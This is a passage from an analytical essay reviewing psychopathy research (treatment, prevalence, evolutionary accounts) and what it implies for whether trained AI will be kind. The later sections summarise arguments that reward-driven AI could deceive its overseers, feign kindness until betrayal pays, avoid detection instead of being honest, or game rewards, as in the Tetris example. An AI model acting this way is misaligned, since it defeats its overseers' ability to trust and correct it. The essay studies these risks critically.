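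One popular explanation is that the program taught psychopathic men to understand other people's feelings, and that they used this skill to exploit people. That would be a good example of cognitive empathy without kindness, but the study didn't test this explanation. The program was so strange that its failure is poor evidence about any treatment a hospital would offer now. Randall Salekin (2002) reviewed 42 treatment studies and found little scientific basis for the belief that psychopathy is untreatable, though many of the studies were weak and some had no comparison group.

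The most encouraging results come from the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin, which takes some of the most violent boys in the state's juvenile prisons. Michael Caldwell and colleagues (2006) studied 141 young offenders with high psychopathy scores. In the two years after release, those who had spent their sentences in ordinary institutions were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offense as those treated at Mendota. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but they couldn't assign boys at random, so some of the difference in outcomes may come from which boys were sent to Mendota.

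### Changed behavior and changed concern

A drop in violence is worth having whatever causes it, but it isn't the same as an increase in kindness. Staff at Mendota rate the boys' behavior every day, and good ratings quickly earn privileges. A boy with no concern for anyone could do well under that system by learning that he gets more of what he wants when he doesn't hit people, like the companies that cooperate because it is profitable.

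Research on children suggests that behavior is easier to change than concern for others. In 2023, Samantha Perlstein and colleagues combined the results of 60 samples of children in treatment for disruptive behavior. Callous children's behavior improved about as much as other children's. Treatment had no clear overall effect on callousness, although programs that worked with parents seemed to reduce it a little.

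Even that small reduction is hard to interpret, because parents often supply the ratings. A mother who has spent three months praising her son and playing with him every day may see him more favorably as a result. He may also have learned to apologize without feeling any more remorse, and she can observe only the apology. Humphreys's result is harder to explain this way, since the children had been in foster care for about a decade, but it also relied on caregiver questionnaires.

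Better evidence would come from testing whether treated children help when they have to give something up and no adult seems to be looking. A researcher who didn't know which children had been treated could give each child some stickers and a chance to share them privately with a child who had none, then repeat the test a year after the program ended. If treatment had changed only which behavior earns rewards, the treated children should keep as many stickers as the untreated ones.

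## How often is concern for others absent, and did evolution fail or favour it?

Most estimates of how many adults are psychopathic fall between about 0.3% and 5%, depending largely on how researchers define psychopathy. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people lack concern for others altogether. The evidence suggests that ordinary variation in a trait everyone has explains callous people somewhat better than a breakdown or a special strategy for exploiting others does.

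Whether callousness is a breakdown or a successful evolutionary strategy matters to the argument that kindness is separable from intelligence. If it is a breakdown, concern for others may depend on parts of the mind that are easily damaged, whereas a successful strategy would mean that some minds do well without much concern.

### Counting psychopaths

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) pooled 16 samples covering 11,497 adults. The overall rate of psychopathy was 4.5%, but rates in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

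| Measure or group | Share counted as psychopathic | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6% to 7.9% |
| PCL-R or its short version | 1.2% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Other measures, mostly questionnaires | 5.4% | 1.9% to 9.5% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0% to 5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7% to 10.6% |
| Workers in certain organizations | 12.9% | 3.2% to 24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6% to 15.8% |
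| Women | 2.9% | 0.5% to 5.9% |

The 4.5% figure is a poor guide to the general public, because seven of the samples were of students and three came from companies and other organizations. The figure for organizations comes from only 668 people, so it is weak evidence that callous people do well in business. With the PCL-R, the estimate for the general population falls to 1.2%. By comparison, 15.7% of the male prisoners in the checklist's North American reference sample score 30 or more, the usual threshold.

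Even 1.2% may be too high an estimate for ordinary adults. Three studies that used the checklist or its short version in community samples found rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.9%, which average 0.27% when weighted by sample size.

### The cut-off decides the answer

Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, applied six definitions of psychopathy to the same 682 people, who had all filled in a standard personality questionnaire. The researchers translated each theory of psychopathy into a list of questionnaire traits, such as low altruism and low self-discipline. A trait counted if the person's score was at least one standard deviation from the average in the psychopathic direction.

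Most of the definitions required about three-quarters of the listed traits for "clinical" psychopathy, and between 0% and 1% of people qualified. When the researchers lowered the requirement to about 60% of the traits, which they called "subclinical" psychopathy, between 0.3% and 4.2% fell into that band. These figures depend on very few people, since 1% of the sample is seven. The participants were also relatives and friends of psychology students, who probably didn't invite estranged relatives.

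The rates are low, but much higher than they would be if the traits were unrelated. The definition based on the PCL-R required at least 9 of 12 traits. About 16% of people are one standard deviation or more from the average in a given direction, so if the traits occurred independently, only about one person in 100,000 would have nine of them. In the Spanish sample, about one in 230 did. Callousness, dishonesty and recklessness tend to go together, but this doesn't show that a natural boundary separates psychopaths from everyone else.

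A single score with a cut-off shows the problem more simply. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off one standard deviation above average classifies 16% of people as psychopaths. At 1.5 standard deviations it is 6.7%, at two it is 2.3%, and at three it is 0.13%. The meta-analysis's highest figure, 21%, comes from a study by Fritzon and colleagues (2017), who put the cut-off at 1.5. Sanz-García and colleagues point out that this choice guarantees a high figure in advance.

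Concern for others varies by degree. We can count how many people fall below a given level, but the count depends on the level we choose.

Measuring behaviour instead of scores doesn't remove the problem. Christoph Engel (2011) pooled more than a hundred dictator games and found that just over a third of players gave nothing to the stranger they were paired with. Few people would conclude that a third of humanity has no concern for others. Many of those players would presumably have given something to a friend, or to a stranger who was hungry.

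Estimates for children have the same weakness. In the British twin studies, roughly a tenth of children counted as very callous because the researchers chose to study the top tenth. Richard Rowe and colleagues (2010) surveyed British children aged 5 to 16 and found conduct disorder in about 2%. Just under half of these had high callous-unemotional traits, so about 1% of all the children had both. Nathalie Fontaine and colleagues (2011) followed more than 9,000 British twins from age 7 to 12 and found that about 5% were highly callous throughout. Callousness rose or fell in other children, so a count based on a single assessment would include some whose callousness later faded.

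### Callousness as a breakdown

According to the disorder account, people evolved mechanisms that make them care about others, and in callous people those mechanisms malfunction. This follows an influential definition by Jerome Wakefield (1992), who calls a condition a disorder if it is harmful and results from a mechanism failing to do what it evolved to do.

Harmful mutations could cause such failures. Selection removes these mutations because carriers leave fewer surviving children, but copying errors produce new ones in every generation. The number of carriers settles at the level where new mutations arise as fast as selection removes them.

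A population of a million people has two million copies of a given gene. If one copy in 100,000 mutates each generation, 20 new faulty copies appear. Suppose one faulty copy is enough to make a person callous, and callous people have 10% fewer surviving children. Each generation then loses a tenth of its faulty copies. Their number stops growing at 200, when the 20 lost each generation equal the 20 gained. Since almost nobody has two faulty copies, about 200 people in a million are callous, or 0.02%.

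One gene therefore can't explain a prevalence of 2%. It would take about 100 genes like this one, or about ten if callousness reduced people's number of surviving children by only 1%.

It is quite plausible that so many genes are involved, since thousands affect the brain. Matthew Keller and Geoffrey Miller (2006) argued that common, heritable mental disorders such as schizophrenia persist because harmful mutations keep arising in a great many genes. But if callousness works this way, with each mutation having a small effect, nearly everyone carries some of them. People would then vary by degree, as they do, and no point on the scale would separate working mechanisms from broken ones.

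The same mutations might also disturb brain development in general. If so, callous people should be slightly less intelligent on average, as the pooled studies of IQ found for the affective facet of psychopathy. A shared genetic cause would weaken the case that concern and intelligence have separate causes.

### Callousness as a strategy

Evolutionary biologists have found selfishness less puzzling than altruism and empathy, according to *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of evolutionary proposals. Exploiting other people often benefits the exploiter. On the adaptation account, some people are callous because callousness helped their ancestors leave more children.

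Mealey (1995), in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, gave the best-known version of the argument that evolution favoured sociopathy. She drew on the idea that emotions such as guilt and love make people reliable partners. Cheating may bring a short-term gain, but others soon stop dealing with a known cheat, so people who feel bad about cheating do better in the long run. Once most people are trustworthy, however, a few can benefit by faking trustworthiness. As fakers become more common, everyone else gets better at spotting them, and faking loses its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection because the value of a trait depends on how common it is.

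Mealey distinguished two kinds of sociopath. Primary sociopaths have an extreme genetic predisposition, and she expected to find a small, fixed percentage of them in every culture. Secondary sociopaths have a milder predisposition and turn to exploiting people in response to the circumstances they grow up in, so their numbers should vary from place to place.

A simple model shows how a callous minority could persist. A callous person surrounded entirely by kind people gains *a* by exploiting them. Only kind people are easy to exploit, so the gain shrinks as callousness spreads, to *a*(1 − *p*) when a share *p* of people are callous. A callous person also loses *k* through retaliation and broken friendships. The advantage of being callous, measured in surviving children, is then *a*(1 − *p*) − *k*.

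The share of callous people grows while this advantage is positive, because they leave more children than kind people do, and shrinks when it is negative. The share settles at *p* = 1 − *k*/*a*, where the advantage is zero.

| Cost relative to gain (*k*/*a*) | Stable share of callous people |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.98 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 1 or more | none |

Nobody has measured *k* or *a*, so the model can fit any prevalence. Finding that 2% of people are callous therefore doesn't support the model.

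Under this model, the share of callous people also seems unlikely to be the same in every culture. It halves if the losses from cheating people rise from 98% to 99% of the gains, and falls to zero if they reach 100%. Those losses surely differ by more than that between a village where everyone is related and a port full of strangers.

The share is steadier under a different assumption, that people become impossible to exploit once they have known a single callous person. If everyone knows 50 people, the gain is *a*(1 − *p*)⁵⁰, and the stable share is 2% when *k*/*a* is 0.36. If that ratio rises to 0.5, the share falls only to 1.4%. The model can therefore produce a roughly fixed percentage, but only with another assumption that nobody has tested.

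The model also does not imply that callous people are a distinct type. The same balance could hold if everyone behaved callously 2% of the time, or if anyone could become callous after certain kinds of childhood. Mealey lists possibilities like these and argues for a combination of inherited types and responses to childhood.

In *The sociopathy of sociobiology* (1995), a commentary on her article, Crusio called her evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and said she had overinterpreted the evidence for genetic causes. In *The sociobiology of sociopathy* (2004), Crusio argued that at least one alternative hypothesis explains her data equally well.

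*Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) reviews the evolutionary theories and raises more specific objections to frequency-dependent selection as an explanation for psychopathy. A standard example of such selection is the bluegill sunfish, in which large males guard nests while small "sneaker" males dart in to mate. The two kinds of male look and behave differently, whereas psychopathic traits vary continuously across people. Biologists also have little evidence of an equivalent to the sneaker in any highly social species.

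Callousness may also have been a greater disadvantage to our ancestors than it is to people now. For most of human history, people lived by hunting and gathering. Modern hunter-gatherers often live in camps of 30 to 40 people, share meat, help raise one another's children and shun those who won't cooperate. The anthropologist Jane Murphy (1976) asked a man from a Yupik community in Alaska what would once have happened to a man who kept lying, stealing and taking advantage of women. He said somebody would have pushed such a man off the ice when nobody else was looking.

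In a camp like that, *k* could easily exceed *a*. Ene and colleagues predict that hunter-gatherers with more psychopathic traits would have fewer surviving descendants, but no study has measured psychopathy in a small-scale society.

### Callousness as ordinary variation

Concern for others may vary for the same reason height and patience do, which is that many genetic variants each have a slight effect and selection acts too weakly on each variant to remove it. If so, people with little concern for others need not be damaged or specially adapted, just as short or impatient people need not be.

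Selection on a single variant can be very weak even when selection on the trait is not. In the study of self-reported empathy described earlier, each of the leading variants accounted for less than 0.02% of the differences between people. A common variant with an effect that size on callousness would shift it by about 0.02 standard deviations. If an increase of one standard deviation in callousness reduced a person's number of surviving children by 2%, the variant would reduce it by only 0.04%. At that rate, the variant would take about 5,500 generations, or roughly 150,000 years, to fall from half of all copies of the gene to a tenth, and mutation would be adding new variants elsewhere in the meantime.

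Selection could be even weaker if the costs and benefits of callousness roughly cancel out. For example, a callous man may lose friends in good times but keep more of his food when it is scarce.

This account overlaps with the disorder account because some of the variants will be mildly harmful mutations. It makes few predictions of its own, so it gains support mainly when tests of the other accounts fail.

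### Do psychopathic people spare their relatives?

Harming your brother reduces the spread of your genes more than harming a stranger does, because your brother carries many of the same genes. If psychopathy evolved as a strategy for exploiting people, we would therefore expect psychopaths to spare their relatives. Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2012) reasoned that if psychopathy is a mental disorder, it would be more likely to disrupt this restraint. *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy* compared the two predictions using the files of 289 violent men from a mental health center in Ontario.

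The victim was a parent, child or full sibling in 32 cases and a more distant blood relative in nine. The other 248 victims, including wives and stepchildren, were not blood relatives. Men with higher PCL-R scores tended to have victims who were less closely related to them. Krupp and colleagues expected the opposite pattern if psychopathy were a disorder.

But the men with high scores were also less likely to have been living with relatives, and people have less opportunity to attack relatives they don't live with. When the researchers left out the 49 men who had lived with relatives, the link weakened and fell just short of statistical significance (p = .065). It remained significant when they left out sexual assaults instead, so a general aversion to incest doesn't explain it.

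The comparison group may be a bigger problem. As Krupp and colleagues note, people who attack relatives are more likely than other offenders to be mentally ill, and some of the men in the study had schizophrenia or another serious mental disorder. If several of the low scorers had attacked a parent while psychotic, the high scorers would appear to spare their families even if they had no special regard for them.

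In *Is psychopathy a disorder or an adaptation?*, Leedom and Hartoonian Almas (2012) object that violent crime is only one way to harm a family. They describe memoirs by the wives and grown children of highly psychopathic people that report emotional, financial and physical abuse. These cases can't show how common such harm is, since people rarely write memoirs about an uneventful home life. Leedom and Hartoonian Almas also point out that a person can refrain from violence without helping anyone. They suggest that psychopathy may be a by-product of selection for social dominance, with no function of its own.

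Krupp's group replied in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder* (2013) that a strategy needs only to direct harm away from relatives, whether or not it helps them. They also argued that a difference in someone's brain isn't evidence of a fault. Neither burglary nor a lifetime of bad behaviour is enough to show that someone is mentally disordered. This is a fair objection to treating every unusual brain scan as a sign of disorder, but it isn't evidence that psychopathy is an adaptation.

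If psychopathic men do spare their relatives, their reasons would also matter. A man who never hits his mother may love her, in which case he has some concern for others, or he may hold back only because he depends on her for a place to live.

### Handedness as a sign of disturbed development

Left- and mixed-handedness are slightly more common in people with schizophrenia and some other mental illnesses, possibly because early disturbances to the brain can affect hand preference. In *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021) used this link to test whether psychopathy is a disorder of brain development. If it is, psychopathic people should be right-handed less often than other people.

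A meta-analysis of 16 comparisons covering 1,818 people found no significant difference in members of the public, offenders or psychiatric patients. The paper concludes that there is no support for the view that psychopathy is a disorder.

The test provides only weak evidence. The difference in handedness between people with schizophrenia and healthy people is about 0.24 standard deviations. The estimated difference between members of the public with high and low psychopathy was 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.32. When the researchers reduced the influence of one very large study, the estimate fell to 0.01, but the interval still reached 0.26. Both intervals include 0.24, so the difference could be as large as the one in schizophrenia. Only the interval for offenders excluded a difference that large, and it barely did so.

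Pullman and colleagues also report that offenders who scored higher on Factor 1 were more often right-handed, while those who scored higher on the impulsive Factor 2 were less often right-handed. This would fit the idea that callous people are healthy and that something has gone wrong in reckless people. But the Factor 1 result appeared only after the researchers removed an outlying study that supplied 420 of the 626 participants. With that study included, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

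Finding no difference in handedness would also fit ordinary variation, so even a much larger study with the same result couldn't show that psychopathy is an adaptation.

### Do callous people have more children?

If callousness were a successful strategy, callous people should leave at least as many descendants as others. The Serbian psychologist Janko Međedović has done much of the research on this question.

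In *Interpersonal and Affective Psychopathy Traits Can Enhance Human Fitness* (2017), Međedović, Petrović and colleagues studied 181 male convicts. Manipulative and grandiose men had more children. Callous men had more children only if they had grown up in harsh conditions, such as a family with substance abuse. In an interview for *Psychopathic personality traits can enhance evolutionary fitness, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2017), Međedović warned that the study did not measure lifetime reproduction and that convicts don't represent the whole population.

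Međedović (2019), in *Complex Relations Between Psychopathy and Fitness May Indicate Adaptive Trade-Offs*, studied 187 people with an average age of 66, so that participants would have finished having children. Those with stronger interpersonal traits of psychopathy had more children but fewer grandchildren. Grandchildren are the better measure of evolutionary success, because children who have no children of their own don't pass on their parents' genes. Manipulative people may have fewer grandchildren because they look after their children less well.

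In the largest of these studies, *Adaptiveness of dark personalities* (2025), Međedović and Hromatko surveyed 690 Croatians. They report that psychopathy predicts having more children and suggest that natural selection may be favoring it. But the simple correlation between psychopathy and number of children was −.01. The positive result appeared only when they adjusted for other traits, including sadism, and for characteristics such as age and education.

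Psychopathy and sadism were strongly correlated (.55), and in the adjusted model their links with number of children were almost equal and opposite (.17 and −.18). People who were more psychopathic than their level of sadism would predict had more children, but people high in both traits, as many psychopathic people are, should have had about as many as anyone else. Selection acts on all of a person's traits together, so the simple correlation is the better guide to whether psychopathic people are now having more children.

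Other studies have had mixed results. *Psychopathic men have more children, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes a survey in which psychopathy was associated with having more children in men but not in women. Carter and colleagues (2018) found that psychopathic people of both sexes had fewer children. Another study by Međedović, described in *New psychology research reveals differences in fertility outcomes* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), found that psychopathic offenders had fewer children, apparently because of their crimes.

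Many of the other studies reviewed by Ene and colleagues measured only things that might affect how many descendants a person has. Psychopathic students report more sexual partners, and psychopathic parents report treating their children worse. The impulsive and antisocial traits are also associated with poorer health. Ene and colleagues conclude that these gains and losses don't add up to a clear advantage or disadvantage.

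Even consistent results would be hard to interpret, because contraception has weakened the link between sex and children. In the Croatian survey, people with less education also had more children, but this is not evidence that leaving school early is an adaptation.

### What the whole species must share

In 1990, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that a complex adaptation such as the eye needs many genes that work together. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so a child reliably inherits the full set only if nearly everyone has it. This argument bears on all three accounts.

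Suppose an adaptation needs 20 gene variants, and a child inherits each one independently. If each variant is present in half the population, only about one child in a million gets all 20. At 90% each, about 12% of children do, and at 99%, about 82%. A complex mechanism for exploiting people therefore couldn't easily persist if only 2% of the population inherited it. The rest of us almost certainly have whatever complex mechanisms callous people use, such as those for lying or reading faces.

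By the same reasoning, if concern for others depends on a complex inherited mechanism, nearly everyone has the genes for that mechanism, including callous people. The differences between people must then come from something simpler, such as genetic variants or experiences that make the mechanism respond more or less strongly.

One exception to the rule is the ruff, a wading bird. Some males defend territories, others display alongside those males, and others pass as females. A block of roughly a hundred genes that birds inherit as a unit determines which kind a male becomes. If humans had a block like this for callousness, it should have a large effect. No one has found such a block, and the studies of empathy found only tiny effects, although they weren't designed to look for rare types of people.

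A single fault can also disable part of a complex mechanism that everyone inherits. Many color-blind men lack one of the three kinds of color receptor because of one faulty gene, but the rest of the eye is normal. Some callous people might similarly be missing something essential to concern. But most of them more likely have the whole mechanism at a low setting, as the experiments on empathy suggested. This also fits a trait that depends on many genes.

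### Did evolution fail to install kindness?

According to the disorder account, selection has spread the genes for concern through the whole species, and callousness occurs when mutations or injuries disrupt a particular person's development. Only this account gives any support to the idea that evolution failed to produce kindness in callous people, and even here the failure is in the person's development.

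On the adaptation account, a lack of concern for others is not a failure of evolution. Selection favored concern in most people and its absence in a few, or it gave everyone the ability to stop caring when caring is a disadvantage. If ordinary variation is the explanation, selection gave almost everyone some concern for others but never fixed the amount precisely. A person with very little concern is then like someone who is unusually short, and it would be odd to call either a failure of evolution.

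The best-supported explanation for callousness is currently ordinary variation, along with some harmful mutations. It explains why callousness has no natural cut-off, and it doesn't depend on callous people having more children or sparing their relatives. The evidence against callousness being an evolved strategy is weaker than the evidence against a distinct callous type, because a strategy that anyone could adopt in harsh conditions would also produce differences of degree.

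On any of these accounts, callous people belong to a species in which selection has acted on concern for others for a very long time. They can show how little concern a person may end up with despite that history, but not what a mind would be like if nothing in its development had ever favored concern.

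## What does the human evidence imply for training an AI?

Human examples show that a capable mind can be either kind or callous, but they don't help much in estimating how likely an AI is to be kind. That depends on why most people come to care about others, and on whether AI training includes the same causes.

Pessimists and optimists about AI mostly agree on the facts about people. Pessimists think humans care because of inborn social instincts, which an AI won't have unless somebody builds them in. Optimists point out that evolution produced caring people without selecting for kindness itself, so developers who deliberately train for it should be able to do at least as well.

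### Why some people expect ruthless AI

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes expects future AI systems that plan ahead and learn mainly by reinforcement learning to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves their goals, unless researchers invent a way to prevent it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. His prediction is not about today's language models.

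Byrnes considers an AI that founds a company and runs it well for years. It would practically never manage this by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may imitate people, by predicting what a skilled person would do and then doing it, or it may have certain results as goals and search for actions that lead to them.

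An AI that chooses actions only by their results is ruthless by default, because any action that works will do. If it earns a reward when its user is happy, drugging the user is one way to earn it. If developers punish it for lying, it has a reason to avoid getting caught but no reason to be honest. Harmless versions have been familiar for years. In the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes mentions a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

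People also plan ahead and learn from rewards, so Byrnes has to explain why most of them aren't ruthless. He says evolution "did go out of its way to make humans non-ruthless" by adding social instincts. In the 2025 essay, he imagines watching a man called Ahmed stand in line for ice cream. Someone without social instincts would learn that Ahmed wants ice cream and that standing in line is how to get it. Most of us would also react to Ahmed himself, perhaps feeling sorry for him if he looked sad. Byrnes thinks a mind that learns from rewards would see only the useful facts by default, and that people find this hard to believe because their own instincts affect everything they see.

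Byrnes describes the instinct he considers most important in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). Most people find others' approval rewarding, even when they only imagine it. A woman can therefore feel proud of returning a lost wallet even if nobody will ever find out. He doubts that you could get the same effect by pressing a reward button whenever you noticed a robot following a rule, because the robot would learn to want you to notice. He adds that some sociopaths arguably lack this instinct.

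Research on psychopathy supports only a claim about people whose social instincts are weak, and Byrnes has to extrapolate from them to a mind that has none. The best explanation of the experiments is that callous people give other people's distress less weight than most of us do, but still give it some.

Byrnes also makes a claim that could explain why callous people might plan badly, though he doesn't use it that way. In his view, most of us keep to long plans because each step brings some approval right away. A man saving for a car feels proud every month and tells his friends how it's going. Someone who cared little about approval would get little immediate reward for saving. An AI that searched directly for results wouldn't need pride to keep going, so it might be callous and still plan well. But if that is right, callous people aren't examples of the kind of mind Byrnes is worried about,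 and the case for expecting such a mind rests on his theory of reinforcement learning.

### Quirks of the human brain

Byrnes says he belongs to a camp whose motto is "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. People in this camp also often argue that human empathy depends on quirks of the human brain. You may imagine a friend's toothache using some of the same machinery that handles your own, which would make imagining it slightly unpleasant. An AI built differently could predict your friend's pain perfectly without having anything that works like discomfort.

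An AI could also win allies without being kind, by building a record of honest dealing or letting others inspect its plans. And if training did make an AI somewhat kind, the AI might lose that kindness when it tried to make its goals consistent. For example, an AI that cared only about people it could see on camera might resolve the inconsistency by caring about everyone or by caring about no one.

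A critic can reply that a long list of quirks makes kindness look more likely, since another mind would have quirks of its own. Whether it does depends on how the quirks combine. Suppose there are ten independent quirks, each with a 20% chance of occurring in some new kind of mind. If any one is enough for a little kindness, the chance of some kindness is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If kindness needs all ten, the chance is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and research on callous people hasn't settled it.

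### Building AI without psychopathic traits

One proposal is to identify what goes wrong in psychopathy and make sure AI systems don't share it. An AI would have to predict how each action will affect others before it acts, with no way to switch this off, and it would learn from punishment as well as reward. The proposal relies on two doubtful experiments described earlier, in which psychopathic prisoners were less distracted by what another figure could see and psychopathic people didn't learn to avoid large losses.

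Predicting how others will feel isn't enough to make an AI kind, since a blackmailer also predicts how his victim will feel. The proposal does require the AI's predictions to influence its decisions, but getting an AI to give enough weight to other people's welfare is the original problem. Learning from punishment may not help either, since the AI might learn to avoid detection instead.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) sets out Byrnes's plan for copying human social instincts into an AI. He would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. He would keep sympathy but not rely on it alone, because an AI that wanted only for people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He thinks ordinary people don't want to do this partly because they also care about others' approval, which makes them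 respect what other people want.

He hopes to learn more from differences in human personality. Genes would be like the settings a programmer chooses before training, and an adult's character like the trained result. If researchers knew which settings tend to produce honest or considerate adults, they might know what to build into an AI. This is still only a plan, and it will probably be difficult because the genetic effects on empathy found so far are tiny. A gene may also act partly by changing how parents treat a child, and an AI would not have that kind of upbringing unless someone provided it.

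### The case for optimism

Most people do grow up to care about others. Byrnes agrees. In the discussion below his essay on ruthless AI, he imagines a retired hospice nurse alone with her dying daughter in a remote house during a blizzard, where nobody will ever know how she behaves. He predicts that more than 90% of mothers in her place would try to comfort their daughter. This is a guess, but few people would dispute it.

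Evolution produced this result by selecting for reproduction, so kindness spread only as far as it helped people leave more descendants or came along with another trait that did. Developers can reward kind behavior in an AI directly, and change the training if they don't like how the AI behaves.

A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* raises a serious objection. Our ancestors did better if they seemed like good allies, and in most people this led to real concern for others, though some are sociopaths. Developers can put similar pressure on an AI, and they can check the result much better than a parent can with a child. They can record everything the AI does, put it in the same situation a thousand times with small changes, and look for signs of deception inside it.

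Byrnes replies that seeming kind and being kind went together in humans for reasons that may not apply to an AI. Evolution couldn't give people a direct desire for as many grandchildren as possible, and people aren't good enough at long-term planning to pursue such a desire ruthlessly. A more capable AI could work out what its overseers were looking for and do it, so a ruthless AI could earn the same rewards as a kind one by copying its behavior.

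The commenter thinks that keeping up a pretense takes effort, and that overseers will become more capable along with the AI. Byrnes answers that we easily keep track of both the plot of a TV show and the lives of its actors. He thinks that most people find lying tiring because it bothers them, and that it wouldn't bother a sociopath.

His point about copying is strong, but it shows only that rewards can't distinguish real kindness from a perfect imitation, not that training would produce the imitation. If a system already has something like concern for others when the rewards begin, strengthening that concern may be easier than building an elaborate pretense from nothing. So what the system learns before then matters a great deal.

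Byrnes also argues that developers aren't quite in the position the optimist imagines. Evolution shaped the brain's rewards over many generations, and each person learns from them during a lifetime. AI developers normally write the reward themselves. Rewarding kind behavior is more like praising a child than designing the instincts that make praise matter to the child.

Even if developers succeeded in copying human concern, it might not be enough for a very powerful AI. People usually live among others who can catch them and retaliate. In his notes on social drives, Byrnes argues both sides of whether kindness depends on this. On the pessimistic side, he observes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught, which an AI with enough power wouldn't need to worry about. On the optimistic side, he says he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure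 he's right, so he must care about honesty as well as approval. He concludes that some good motives could survive an extreme difference in power, but only under the right conditions. Research on psychopathy provides little evidence on this question, because nobody studied had that kind of power.

### What language models learn from people

Optimists can also point to how language models are trained. The models first learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people who aren't callous. Byrnes accepts that this makes present models mostly safe. In ordinary writing, a character who behaves kindly is seldom plotting a betrayal, so a model that continues the text as a person would will mostly be kind without plotting one either.

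*Foom & Doom 2* includes a diagram of how later training might change this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after learning from text, 50% of a model's behavior is muddled or rude, 45% is kind and stays kind, and 5% is kind only until betrayal would benefit the model. Human raters then reward kind behavior, which removes the muddled or rude half. The raters can't tell the two sorts of kindness apart, so the ratio between them stays at nine to one. The model now behaves well all the time, but 10% of its good behavior would end once betrayal became beneficial.

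Developers next reward the model for succeeding at difficult tasks by whatever means. Suppose each round of this training makes unreliable kindness 20% more common relative to reliable kindness. After ten rounds, the ratio of unreliable to reliable kindness has risen from 1:9 to about 6.2:9, so the unreliable share of the good behavior has risen from 10% to about 41%. Byrnes thinks developers can reduce this effect, for example by fixing tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it. He also says he doesn't know whether the kindness of language models will last as they become more powerful.

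He is much more confident that systems going far beyond what humans already know will be ruthless by default. He thinks either language models will always depend mainly on imitation, and some other kind of AI will overtake them, or developers will find a way for them to go further by searching for results. He expects ruthlessness in both cases and says it hardly matters to him which one happens. His forecast that language models can't get that far by imitation is the riskier part of this argument, because these models have kept passing limits that people predicted for them.

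To explain why imitation would stop helping, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of AI systems in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop whole new sciences, as humanity did, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks this has to be a measure of success. The more they learn by that measure, the less they are influenced by what they originally learned from human text.

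Other commenters reply that an AI could judge new ideas partly by the values it already has, as people do, and that developers could keep training its character as it learns. Human history gives this some support, since people invented farming, calculus and the jet engine without losing their concern for their friends. But every human child inherits much the same social instincts, however much earlier generations have learned. A language model has no such fixed instincts, so character training would have to replace them for as long as the model kept learning.

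Byrnes (2026), in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, still holds that careful thought about superintelligent AI gives good reasons to expect ruthlessness unless someone makes a breakthrough. Because this argument is about how such systems would work, psychopathy adds little reason to believe its conclusion, though it makes that conclusion easier to imagine.

### Why the human success rate settles so little

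Kindness might come easily to any mind that grows up among others, or it might require special instincts that nearly every human inherits. In both cases, most people would be kind, and genetic faults, neglect and bad luck could produce a callous minority. We therefore can't tell which is true by counting kind and callous people. But an AI without human instincts could easily become kind only in the first case.

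Better evidence would come from people who had every opportunity to learn kindness but lacked something inborn. The two patients who suffered brain injuries in infancy come closest. Their cases slightly favor the idea of special instincts, but they never learned to look after themselves either.

One capable but unkind person is enough to refute the idea that capability guarantees kindness. Someone could still argue that the guarantee starts at a level of intelligence no human has reached, and no study of people could refute that.

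The existence of kind people doesn't prove that a powerful AI could be reliably kind, because an AI would be a different sort of mind. Byrnes calls the human example "highly suggestive but not an airtight proof." He leaves open that kindness might depend on growing up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed.

### A million people and a million copies

People share a basic human design, but each person has a different mix of genes and a different childhood. An AI model comes from one training run, and its developer can then make as many copies as the available computers can handle.

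Suppose that 1% of training runs produced a callous model. If companies carried out 20 independent runs, the chance of at least one callous model would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Every copy of that model would also be callous.

The 1% figure is invented, and the human rate of psychopathy is not an estimate of the true rate for AI. The human rate is the share of people, shaped by human genes and upbringings, who score above a cut-off that researchers chose. The rate for AI could be far lower or close to 100%, and it could vary with the training method.

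Copying a model changes the risk, even if the model is no more likely to be callous than a person is. If 1% of people are callous, a population of a million has about 10,000 callous people, and the other 990,000 can warn each other, lock their doors and call the police. If a model has a 1% chance of being callous, there is a 1% chance that all of its million copies are callous and a 99% chance that none are. The average number is 10,000 in both cases, but if the model is callous, there are no kind copies to restrain the others.

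Real training runs aren't independent, since developers use similar methods and much of the same text. In the extreme case, a shared flaw has a 1% chance of making all 20 models callous, and otherwise none are. Compared with independent runs, the chance of at least one callous model falls from 18% to 1%, but the chance that all 20 are callous rises from practically zero to 1%.

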